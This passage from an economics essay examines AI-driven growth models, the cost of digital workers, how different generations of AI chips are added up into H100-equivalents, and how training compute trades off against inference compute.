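| Restrepo | Chips and human workers | Output only |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | Stock of computers; number of researchers | The spending from which they build the stock |
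| Caballero | Human workers | All capital, including AI |

### From the price of a digital worker to the growth rate

Suppose digital workers can do everything people do, and have become so numerous that human workers no longer affect the total. Output is

Y = A × K^α × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of digital workers, K is other capital in units of output, and A is the level of technology. Each year the economy invests a share s_K of its output in other capital and a share s_N in digital workers, who cost p each. If nothing wears out, K rises by s_K × Y a year and N by s_N × Y/p. Dividing each increase by the existing stock gives the growth rates of the two inputs:

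g_K = s_K × A × (N/K)^(1−α)

g_N = (s_N/p) × A × (K/N)^α

If N grows faster than K, the ratio N/K rises, which speeds up K and slows down N. The two rates therefore converge on a common rate, g. To find it, raise the first equation to the power α and the second to the power 1 − α, and multiply them. The ratio N/K cancels out:

g = A × s_K^α × (s_N/p)^(1−α)

Output also grows at g, because increasing both inputs by 20% increases output by 20%.

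In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't sustain growth because nobody can use output to buy more people. As capital accumulates and the workforce stays roughly fixed, each addition of capital is worth less than the last. If investment can buy workers too, the diminishing returns disappear and growth continues at rate g without any technical progress.

Doubling both investment shares doubles g. Halving p multiplies g by 2^(1−α), or about 1.57 with GATE's α of 0.35. That would raise growth from 20% a year to about 31%, enough to count as explosive.

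Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers into almost the same formula, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour. They choose A to match American output in 2019, and divide investment between digital workers and other capital to maximise growth. Growth is then 1262 × s × p^(−0.7), where s is the share of output saved and p is in dollars.

To estimate p, they assume that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain, and they use Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. They estimate that a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year, so a digital worker costs $15,000. Growth then reaches 30% if the economy saves a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have.

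FLOP cancel in the division that gives p, so counting in H100-years, the work one H100 chip does in a year, should give the same price. But on Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, an H100 that is busy 40% of the time performs about 5 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a digital worker needs 0.6 of a chip. The chip and three years of electricity cost $60,000, which makes about $36,000 per worker instead of $15,000.

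Changing the unit can't have caused that. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar per year seems to be roughly what a dollar buys over the chip's whole three-year life. (GATE starts from 10¹⁸.) At $36,000 per worker, explosive growth requires a saving rate of about 37%. Electricity is also arguably a running cost that doesn't belong in the price of an investment. Without it, a digital worker costs about $18,000 and the required saving rate is 23%.

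Other doubts about p are larger. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain go up to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would raise Erdil and Besiroglu's price to $150,000 and the required saving rate to 100% of output. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. They also leave out the cost of robots. An industrial robot costs on the order of $100,000, so if every digital worker needed one, the price would be $115,000 and the economy would have to save 83% of its output. Faster depreciation would also raise the required saving rate, from 20% to 40% if the capital stock lost about 30% of its value a year.

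The growth rate depends on how many dollars of chips, electricity and machinery it takes to replace a person. An inventory of hardware doesn't provide that figure, so a better unit for computing power would not settle these questions. Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price constant, whereas GATE makes rapid expansion of the chip stock very expensive. They acknowledge that a constant price ignores the effect of demand, and demand would be enormous in the economy they describe.

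### Why growth might accelerate

Growth is fast but steady if p is constant, and it speeds up if p falls. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years. If p fell at that pace, an economy that began growing at 20% would grow at 31% after two and a half years and at about 49% after five.

Output grows at least this fast even before N and K have settled into their new ratio. Its growth rate is a weighted average of g_K and g_N, and the formula for g is the geometric mean with the same weights, which can never exceed that average. Better algorithms also lower p and, as in GATE, get more out of existing chips.

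Growth also accelerates if AI does the research that raises A. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the outcome depends on two numbers. One is d, the returns to scale, defined so that doubling every input that investment can buy multiplies output by 2^d. The other is r, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. If r + d is greater than 1, each rise in output leads to an even larger proportional rise, and output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. In practice, this means growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

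Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States. The condition then holds if d is above 0.68. Most economists would expect d to be close to 1 if investment can buy every input, including labour.

The research loop may not need more chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI labour is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so AI that improves its own algorithms adds researchers on the same hardware. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates reducing the compute AI needs from extending AI to more tasks. Extending AI to more tasks without also making it more efficient spreads the same effective compute over more work and cannot sustain exponential growth.

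Restrepo also lets AI do research but finds no explosion in growth. In his model, output grows at 1 + 1/β times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Bloom's estimate corresponds to a β of about 3, so if compute grew by 30% a year, output would grow by about 40%. Restrepo writes that growth would explode only if the amount of compute did.

But Restrepo takes the path of compute as given, so extra output cannot buy extra chips. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on compute at a constant price, his equations would produce accelerating growth. Restrepo, Erdil and Besiroglu agree on most of what AI could do, but Restrepo differs from the other two on whether a richer economy could buy proportionally more chips, which again depends on p.

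### The tasks that remain for people

The main objection is that N has to stand for all labour. If people must still do some essential tasks, part of the workforce cannot grow through investment. Adding more chips then brings diminishing returns, and output approaches a ceiling. Some tasks may stay with people because they are too hard for AI, because the law reserves them for people, or because customers prefer a human therapist or teacher.

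Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the ceiling is very high. Using the same algebra as GATE, they calculate how much output would rise if the economy had unlimited input on every task except a fraction f that only people can do. If f is 10% and tasks are moderately strong complements (ρ = −1), output rises 100-fold. Even if f is 25% and ρ is −2, which they consider pessimistic, output rises eightfold.

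An economy growing at 30% a year takes about 8 years to grow eightfold and 17 or 18 years to grow 100-fold. If the transition is shorter than that, growth during it is explosive despite the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition. A 100-fold increase spread evenly over 40 years is only 12% a year, but they expect most of it to come late, because automating the last few tasks removes the tightest constraints.

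The reply has several weaknesses, some of which Erdil and Besiroglu point out themselves. It generously assumes unlimited input. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people on each task, output could rise at most tenfold even with full automation, and they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also concede that nothing in the argument shows that f is below 25%. Their range for ρ comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, not of how well abundant automated work makes up for scarce human work, and past data contain little evidence on the latter.

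The reply also establishes only a burst of growth. For growth to continue, the remaining human work has to be dispensable. Restrepo makes this precise by calling work supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. All other work is a bottleneck. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. If people do only supplementary work, they do not limit growth. Restrepo proves that an efficient economy with enough compute automates every bottleneck, but he assumes that AI can do all work with a finite amount of compute.

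*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) avoids the ceiling in another way. People and capital may be complements at any given level of automation, but AI takes over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. This keeps raising the ceiling, and output can become infinite in finite time. Korinek and Suh also prove that runaway growth is possible before automation is complete. For that result, however, they assume that tasks substitute for one another much more easily than in the rest of their paper, so an abundance of some can always make up for a shortage of others.

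Full automation would still leave inputs that nobody can produce, such as land and minerals. When Korinek and Suh add such an input to their model, growth eventually stops, because the return on new capital falls until nobody wants to build more. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that growth must eventually stop, but calculate that energy use could first grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

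*AI industrial takeoff*, a series on the forum LessWrong, considers the case where AI has replaced all labour and the remaining limit is how fast machines, factories and power plants can reproduce themselves. It calculates this speed from government input-output tables, which record the inputs used to produce each commodity. This approach doesn't require a total for capital, and the maximum growth rate is the same whether each commodity is measured in tonnes, units or dollars' worth.

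## Adding up different generations of chips

Growth models that measure AI hardware in FLOP treat old and new chips as different amounts of the same thing, in proportion to their rated speeds. But a chip has more than one rated speed, and the share of a rated speed that it reaches in practice depends on its memory, its links to other chips, the software and the workload.

### Number formats

A chip can work with numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit format uses 16 binary digits for each number, and an 8-bit format uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip performs roughly twice as many operations each time the length halves. Neural networks tolerate the rounding well, and developers now often use 8 or even 4 bits. A multiplication counts as one operation whether it uses 4 bits or 16.

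The H100's speed therefore depends on the number format. Nvidia's data sheet lists 34 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) for standard 64-bit arithmetic and 3,958 for 8-bit arithmetic, more than a hundred times as many. The figures for short formats assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips half of a model's weights because they are zero. For ordinary models the speeds are half as high, 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same two figures for the H200, the H100's successor.

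The format also affects comparisons between chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) count Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, as about 2.5 H100s. But the B200 can also perform 9,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H100 has no 4-bit mode and reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s at its fastest format, so the ratio between the chips' top speeds is about 4.5. That ratio is better for models that work well at 4 bits, and 2.5 is better for the rest.

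### Memory and the roofline rule

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Engineers combine bandwidth and peak speed in the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a job requires for each byte fetched. If it is low, bandwidth rather than peak speed limits how fast the job runs.

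The H100 and H200 make a clean test. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes the H200 as the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's specifications are consistent with this. They list identical peak speeds for the two chips, but memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 4.8 TB/s for the H200.

| Operations per byte | H100, TFLOP/s | H200, TFLOP/s | H100s that one H200 replaces |
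| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 335 | 480 | 1.43 |
| 250 | 838 | 989 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 989 | 989 | 1.00 |

A stock of 1,000 H100s and 1,000 H200s is therefore equivalent to 2,000 H100s for jobs with 1,000 operations per byte, and to about 2,430 for jobs with 100. No fixed weight for the H200 is right for both kinds of job, so the chips don't meet the condition for adding them into one total.

Training is usually at the high end of the table because the chip processes a lot of text together and uses each weight many times after fetching it. Generating text is at the low end. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the whole model for each token. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits takes up about 70 gigabytes (GB). *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture* gives a figure of about 1.6 operations per byte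 for generating text. At that ratio, the roofline rule gives 7.7 TFLOP/s for an H200, less than 1% of its 16-bit peak.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. With 100 users, the operations per byte of weights rise about a hundredfold, though the overall gain is smaller because the chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory. Each user also gets a slower answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes benchmark results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, a rack of 72 linked chips. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. The busier system produced 61 times as many tokens per second, but whether its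 output is worth 61 times as much depends on how much people value a quick answer.

Memory size matters as well as memory speed. Wing reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, although its bandwidth is only 1.43 times the H100's. The larger memory probably explains much of the difference, since it can hold more conversations at once. Memory size can also determine whether a model fits at all. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 1,053 GB at 16 bits. Eight H200s can hold that, but eight H100s have only 640 GB in total, so their owner has to compress the model or spread it over more machines.

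### Links and software

Large models run on groups of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra chips both in racks that link 72 of them (the GB300) and in servers that link eight (the B300). Nexithon Technologies reports an estimate that each chip has about 1.9 times as much inference capacity in the rack as in the server. An inventory of chips misses this difference, whatever weight it gives each chip.

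A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) describes the usual measure, which divides the operations per second that a model's calculations require by the chip maker's peak figure. Utilisation distorts an index because it varies. If every chip ran at 40%, all the totals would be too high by the same factor and the index would be unaffected. Epoch AI's analysis of China's computing capacity describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Developers still preferred Western chips for training, although the Chinese hardware was catching up in its specifications. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers not to expect a model trained on one chip to run well on another without adjustment.

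In tests by SemiAnalysis, the ranking of two Nvidia chips by output depended on the job. At one setting, the GB300 produced 17% more tokens per chip than its predecessor, the GB200. When each user needed 187 tokens per second, the GB200 produced 16% more. The GB300 is an upgrade of the same design, so the reversal probably comes from software or setup. A ranking of chips by output can therefore reverse for purely technical reasons, even though a change in the rate of profit cannot reverse their ranking by rated speed.

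Counting the operations chips actually perform, instead of the ones they could perform, would not solve the problem either, because the count would treat repeated calculations as useful work. Nexithon Technologies describes an experiment in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran coding agents, AI systems that write software over many steps, on one server with eight B300 chips. Without shared storage for earlier calculations, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated calculations the system had already done. Adding that storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold.

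### H100-equivalents and the world stock

Estimating the world's total AI hardware still requires a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of one H100's.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type exist. Most companies don't publish these numbers, so for Nvidia it divides the revenue from each type by an estimated price (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). It then multiplies each number by the chip's performance relative to an H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100s, and the B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5, which is also the ratio of their rated 8-bit speeds to the H100's.

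Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that provide a check on the counts. Up to October 2025, the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, Huang's figures come to 11.5 million and Epoch AI's to about 10.7 million, or 7% less.

The weights can cause a larger error. Epoch AI counts each H200 as one H100 because the specifications are similar and Nvidia does not report sales of the two separately. If half of those 4 million chips were H200s, the 4 million would do as much work as 4.9 million H100s on tasks with 100 operations per byte.

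In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e. Running at full speed for a year, these chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁹ operations at 8 bits, or half as many at 16. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add another 25 million and bring the total to roughly 40 million by year-end, before subtracting scrapped chips.

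Cottier and Bye used H100e to compare two data centres. One, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used that and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, worth 81,000 H100e in total. The other, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is the largest in the world and has about 14 times as many H100e. If it contained only B200s and B300s, it would have around 450,000 chips, four times as many as Horinger, and the rest of the gap would come from each chip counting for more H100e.

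The estimate for Horinger has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 31 times, even if Cottier and Bye's figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right.

For inference, it is uncertain how much weight each chip should get. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps. The ratio is only 2.5 when the chips are compared by 8-bit speed.

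According to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, agentic work depends heavily on memory because each step's results make the model's input much longer, the model's replies are short, and the same opening text is repeated at every step. A system with enough memory can keep its earlier calculations and reuse them.

If Colossus 2 contained only GB300s and a 910C were still worth 0.76 H100s, the gap on agentic work would be a factor of about 140 instead of 14. But Huawei's servers at Horinger also link chips into large groups, which may raise the chips' weight on agentic work too.

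Even with a better index, a newer chip's advantage over an older one depends on the job. Nvidia reports that on one benchmark of coding agents, the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much per megawatt as the H200 when running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. These are a seller's best cases, but the second figure is about five times the first, even though both models were doing the same type of work.

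### Chips made for inference

The exchange rate is even less stable for chips designed mainly for inference. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* notes that Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, now serves OpenAI's models, and that Nvidia absorbed the team behind another inference chip, the Groq LPU, in a $20 billion deal. Both designs keep the data they need in fast on-chip memory. According to *AI Hardware Memory Systems*, this memory has 200 times the bandwidth of the type used in the H200, for the same power.

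Suppose a chip had the H200's peak speed and 200 times its bandwidth. It would reach its full 989 TFLOP/s when generating text for one user, at 1.6 operations per byte, while the H200 would reach only 7.7. One such chip would therefore replace almost 130 H200s on that job. It would replace two on jobs with 100 operations per byte, and only one on most training. On real chips of this kind, the on-chip memory also takes up so much space that a large model needs many chips. The question of how to count such chips does not arise in Epoch AI's sales database, which covers only Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia and so leaves Cerebras out of the world total.

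Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are less extreme. Companies use them for both training and inference, and Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes tests in which Trainium3 and the TPU sometimes generated tokens at a lower cost than the GB300. It attributes Trainium3's results to the chip's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain.

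### Logical compute

Lu offers a way around some of these difficulties. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its training compute. Its simplest form is

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

where L is the loss, E is the level below which it cannot fall, C is training compute, and K and κ are constants. Lu argues that C should mean "logical compute", the operations that a standard version of the model would need if it used all its weights for every token and one number format throughout. For such a model, C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

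Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of logical compute on any hardware. If 10,000 H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, training takes about 18 days. If 8-bit arithmetic works equally well at the same utilisation, it takes about 9 days. In Lu's terms, the logical compute is the same and the efficiency has doubled.

Lu's evidence is that scaling laws have continued to hold as developers changed formats and designs. That is less surprising than it sounds, because researchers usually calculate C from N and D, without using hardware data. Still, the laws' continued accuracy makes logical compute a sensible unit for a training total like GATE's C_T, which is used to predict what a model can do.

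Logical compute doesn't solve the problem of adding up different chips. It is the chips' output, so calculating it from a hardware inventory requires knowing their efficiency, which differs from chip to chip. Lu splits efficiency into contributions from silicon, number formats, model design and systems, but concedes that these interact strongly.

Lu's distinction shows how effective compute could count the same gain twice. When developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, an economist could record the gain as a doubling of the compute stock, by using the 8-bit rating, or as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Doing both would quadruple effective compute when training had only become twice as fast.

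Logical compute also helps least with inference, where the ratings are worst. Lu's argument covers pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He hopes it extends to inference but acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a scaling law there.

### When a rough index is good enough

An economist could reply that precision matters little when the total grows this fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a 43% error, the largest the roofline rule gives for the H200, equals less than four months of growth. If the index is too low by the same percentage every year, the error does not affect the growth rate.

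The reply works best when growth comes mainly from more chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the change in their average weight contributed only a factor of 1.2. Most of the growth would remain even if the weights were badly wrong.

An index of rated speed misstates growth when its error grows. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the new index with chip sales and found that capacity for agentic work had grown 4.6-fold while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted three years, agentic capacity would grow 97-fold and rated compute 18-fold. They may not last, since some of the difference could be a one-off gain from the spread of 72-chip racks. But on these figures, an index of rated speed would be too low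 by a factor of 1.8 after one year.

In GATE, such an index would make the digital workforce too small by the same factor. The error also affects the growth formula for an economy run by digital workers, because the formula depends on their price, p. If chips do 1.8 times as much useful work per rated FLOP each year, p falls by that factor on top of any fall in the price of a FLOP. With GATE's α of 0.35, this alone multiplies the growth rate by about 1.45 a year. The error matters less for training, because training depends more on peak speed and because GATE's automation curve responds only to the logarithm of training compute.

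A comparison of two stocks at the same date has no growth to mask an error in the weights. A 43% error would leave most of the 14-fold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger, but a tenfold error would completely change the comparison. The choice of unit can also change how fast one country seems to be catching up. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a lead in compute output that falls only from about 220-fold to 100-fold.

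## Adding training compute to inference compute

Even if every AI chip in the world were an H100, its owner could still use it for either training or inference. *GATE* adds the two together in one budget, which is a valid limit on what the chips can do. But a growth model also has to represent what the operations produce, and a FLOP of training produces something quite different from a FLOP of inference.

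### A fixed cost and a running cost

Training produces weights, which economists would call a non-rival good because any number of copies of a model can use the same weights at once without depleting them. The developer pays for training once, so the training cost per answer falls as the number of users grows. The inference cost per answer does not, because each answer requires its own operations. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, notes that a company can't make up for such costs by serving more users.

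The amount of inference that a FLOP of training can replace therefore depends on how much people use the model. In an example from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 to run it. If using ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute to a tenth with no loss of quality, the developer can switch to 10 zettaFLOP of each, so 9 extra zettaFLOP of training replace 90 of inference. The table repeats the calculation for models with fewer users.

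| Inference with the original training (zettaFLOP) | Inference with ten times the training | Inference saved per FLOP of extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The chips and algorithms are the same in every row, but the value of one training FLOP ranges from 0.1 to 10 inference FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* builds a production function from this trade-off. Let T be training compute, I inference compute and f(T, I) output. The derivation assumes that doubling I doubles output, and that a developer who divides training compute by x can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. Choosing x = T gives

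f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = I × T^c × f(1, 1)

so output is proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, 200 units of compute produce 10,000 units of output if the developer splits them evenly, but only 1,900 if 190 of them go to training. The sum of the two is the same in both cases and doesn't predict output. A valid index exists, but it is the product I × T^c.

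The sum can still work if developers always choose the best split between training and inference, because output then depends only on the total. The best split puts a share c/(1 + c) of all compute into training, which is half when c = 1 and two-thirds when c = 2. But to choose it, developers would have to foresee how many people will use a model before they train it, and Epoch AI concedes that they can't do this perfectly.

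With the best split, output is proportional to total compute raised to the power 1 + c, so at c = 1 doubling compute quadruples output. In a toy economy where AI systems make chips and chips are the only capital, growth accelerates without any research. Epoch AI expects such increasing returns to last for only a limited number of doublings. If they continued forever, generating a token would eventually take less than one operation.

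### GATE's exchange rate

GATE has its own version of the trade-off, which it uses to decide which tasks AI can do. A model's capability is

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is training compute and ι (iota) is the largest multiple of the normal inference compute that a developer can usefully spend on a task. The parameter m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that replace one tenfold increase in training. It plays the same role as c, and GATE's documentation puts it between 1 and 2. For a model trained with 10³⁰ eFLOP, an ι of 100 and an m of 2, capability is 10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹. A hundred times the inference stands in for ten times the training.

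On the rising part of GATE's default automation curve, an ι of 100 corresponds to about 15 percentage points of automation if m is 2 and 30 if m is 1.

The extra inference raises the cost of a digital worker. GATE calculates the inference compute needed to match one human on a task as

R = R_min × max(1, C_task / C_T)^m

R_min is the least inference compute the task ever needs, and C_task is the training compute at or above which a model needs only R_min. If m is 2, a model with a tenth of C_task needs 100 times R_min, so the compute that would have run 1,000 digital workers runs only 10. A model with a hundredth of C_task would need 10,000 times R_min. That is above the limit of 100 times, so the model can't do the task at all, however much compute the planner allocates.

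GATE needs these limits because its evidence on the trade-off covers only a narrow range. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied several ways of exchanging training compute for inference compute, and Epoch AI reports their results in orders of magnitude. The table converts them to multiples and adds the value of m that each pair implies.

| Technique | Largest change in training | Largest change in inference | Implied m |
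| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× | 0.6 |
| Searching ahead through possible moves in a game | 40× | 40× | 1.0 |
| Removing weights from a trained model | 10× | 10× | 1.0 |
| Making many attempts that are cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 2.0 |
| Making many attempts that are costly to check | 10× | 28× | 1.5 |

By their rule of thumb, each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can combine techniques, but the combined range rarely exceeds a few orders of magnitude, according to GATE's documentation. The range can also shrink. For example, searching ahead in a game gains almost nothing once a model plays nearly perfectly.

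The wide range for attempts that are easy to check is unusual. A programmer can run a test on each of a million candidate programs and keep one that passes, but nobody can test a million business plans this way. So even with the same model, the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on whether people want programs or business plans.

### Reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, repeated the comparison including these models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million.

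Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is closer to 1.2. The difference is also measured in tokens, while I × T^c and GATE's formula both need it in FLOP. A model with ten times the training compute usually has more weights, so each token takes more operations. If it had three times as many weights, the 14-fold gap in tokens would be less than fivefold in FLOP, and m would be about 0.7, below GATE's range.

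In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores in every period stop rising beyond some number of tokens, though that number is usually higher for newer models. The exchange rate also varies a lot between tests. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of AI agents.

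Inference use can also rise without substituting for training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. If a model uses ten times the tokens on a job ten times as long, its token use per unit of work has not changed. An economist who estimated m from total token use would mistake some of this extra work for substitution.

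### Reinforcement learning

Developers turn ordinary language models into reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the operations go into generating the attempts, which is inference. The compute used to write a proof counts as training compute if the proof is for a grader and as inference compute if the same proof is for a customer.

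Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of more inference depend heavily on whether developers use it to serve outside users or to train models inside the laboratory. Inference used for training produces improvements that every later copy of the model can use.

Some inference improves future models without being part of any training run. OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-5.6, quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute is technically inference, but if the code helps build a better model, it contributes to future capabilities as training compute does.

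Within training, RL and pre-training also have very different returns. Ord compared RL with inference using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

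Ord then extends the comparison to pre-training, where each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as its predecessor. He estimates that a similar improvement would take 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much RL compute.

These exchange rates are between multiples of compute, so the value of an additional FLOP of RL depends on how much RL the developer already does. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing RL tenfold then raises total training compute by only 9%, and on Ord's estimate it gives the same benefit as letting the model write three times as many tokens per answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase gives the same benefit but raises total training compute by 450%. A running total like GATE's C_T would therefore grow by very different amounts for the same improvement.

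Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but warns against relying on the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from slopes estimated from a few data points. Better RL methods can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, performance improved more than twice as fast with one method as with another for the same increase in compute. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the total, so OpenAI's early charts probably understate what RL can do now.

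It is also hard to tell how much each kind of compute contributes. In comparisons between an ordinary model and a reasoning model, Ord attributed 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% of the gain on a set of practice AIME questions to longer answers, and the rest to RL with answer length held fixed. But RL also taught the model to make good use of long answers, so most of the gain needed both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast on three of four measures. Longer inference and heavier RL arrived within the same few months, so these trends can't be used to separate their effects.

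### Operations in different years

Training happens before anyone uses the model, and inference continues for as long as people use it, so adding the two combines operations from different years. In an invented example, two methods provide the same service for five years. Method X needs 100 units of compute for training now and 30 units for inference each year. Method Y trains for longer, needing 160 units now and 15 each year.

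Over five years, X uses 100 + 5 × 30 = 250 units of compute and Y uses 160 + 5 × 15 = 235. Y uses less in total, but its owner has to pay for 60 more units today to save 15 in each of the five years. The table gives each method's cost in today's money, assuming that a unit of compute always costs 1 and that the owner pays for inference at the end of each year.

| Interest rate | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
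| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 250 | 235 |
| 5% | 230 | 225 |
| 7.9% | 220 | 220 |
| 10% | 214 | 217 |

X is cheaper at any interest rate above about 7.9%. This is the problem of machines A and B again, with compute in place of labour. We can count the operations without an interest rate, but we need one to tell from that count which method is cheaper.

In general, if a method uses F_t units of compute in year t, at a price of p_t per unit, its cost in today's money is

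Σ p_t × F_t / (1 + r)^t

Ranking methods by total FLOP gives the same order as ranking them by this sum only if p_t / (1 + r)^t is the same in every year. If the price is constant, this requires an interest rate of zero.

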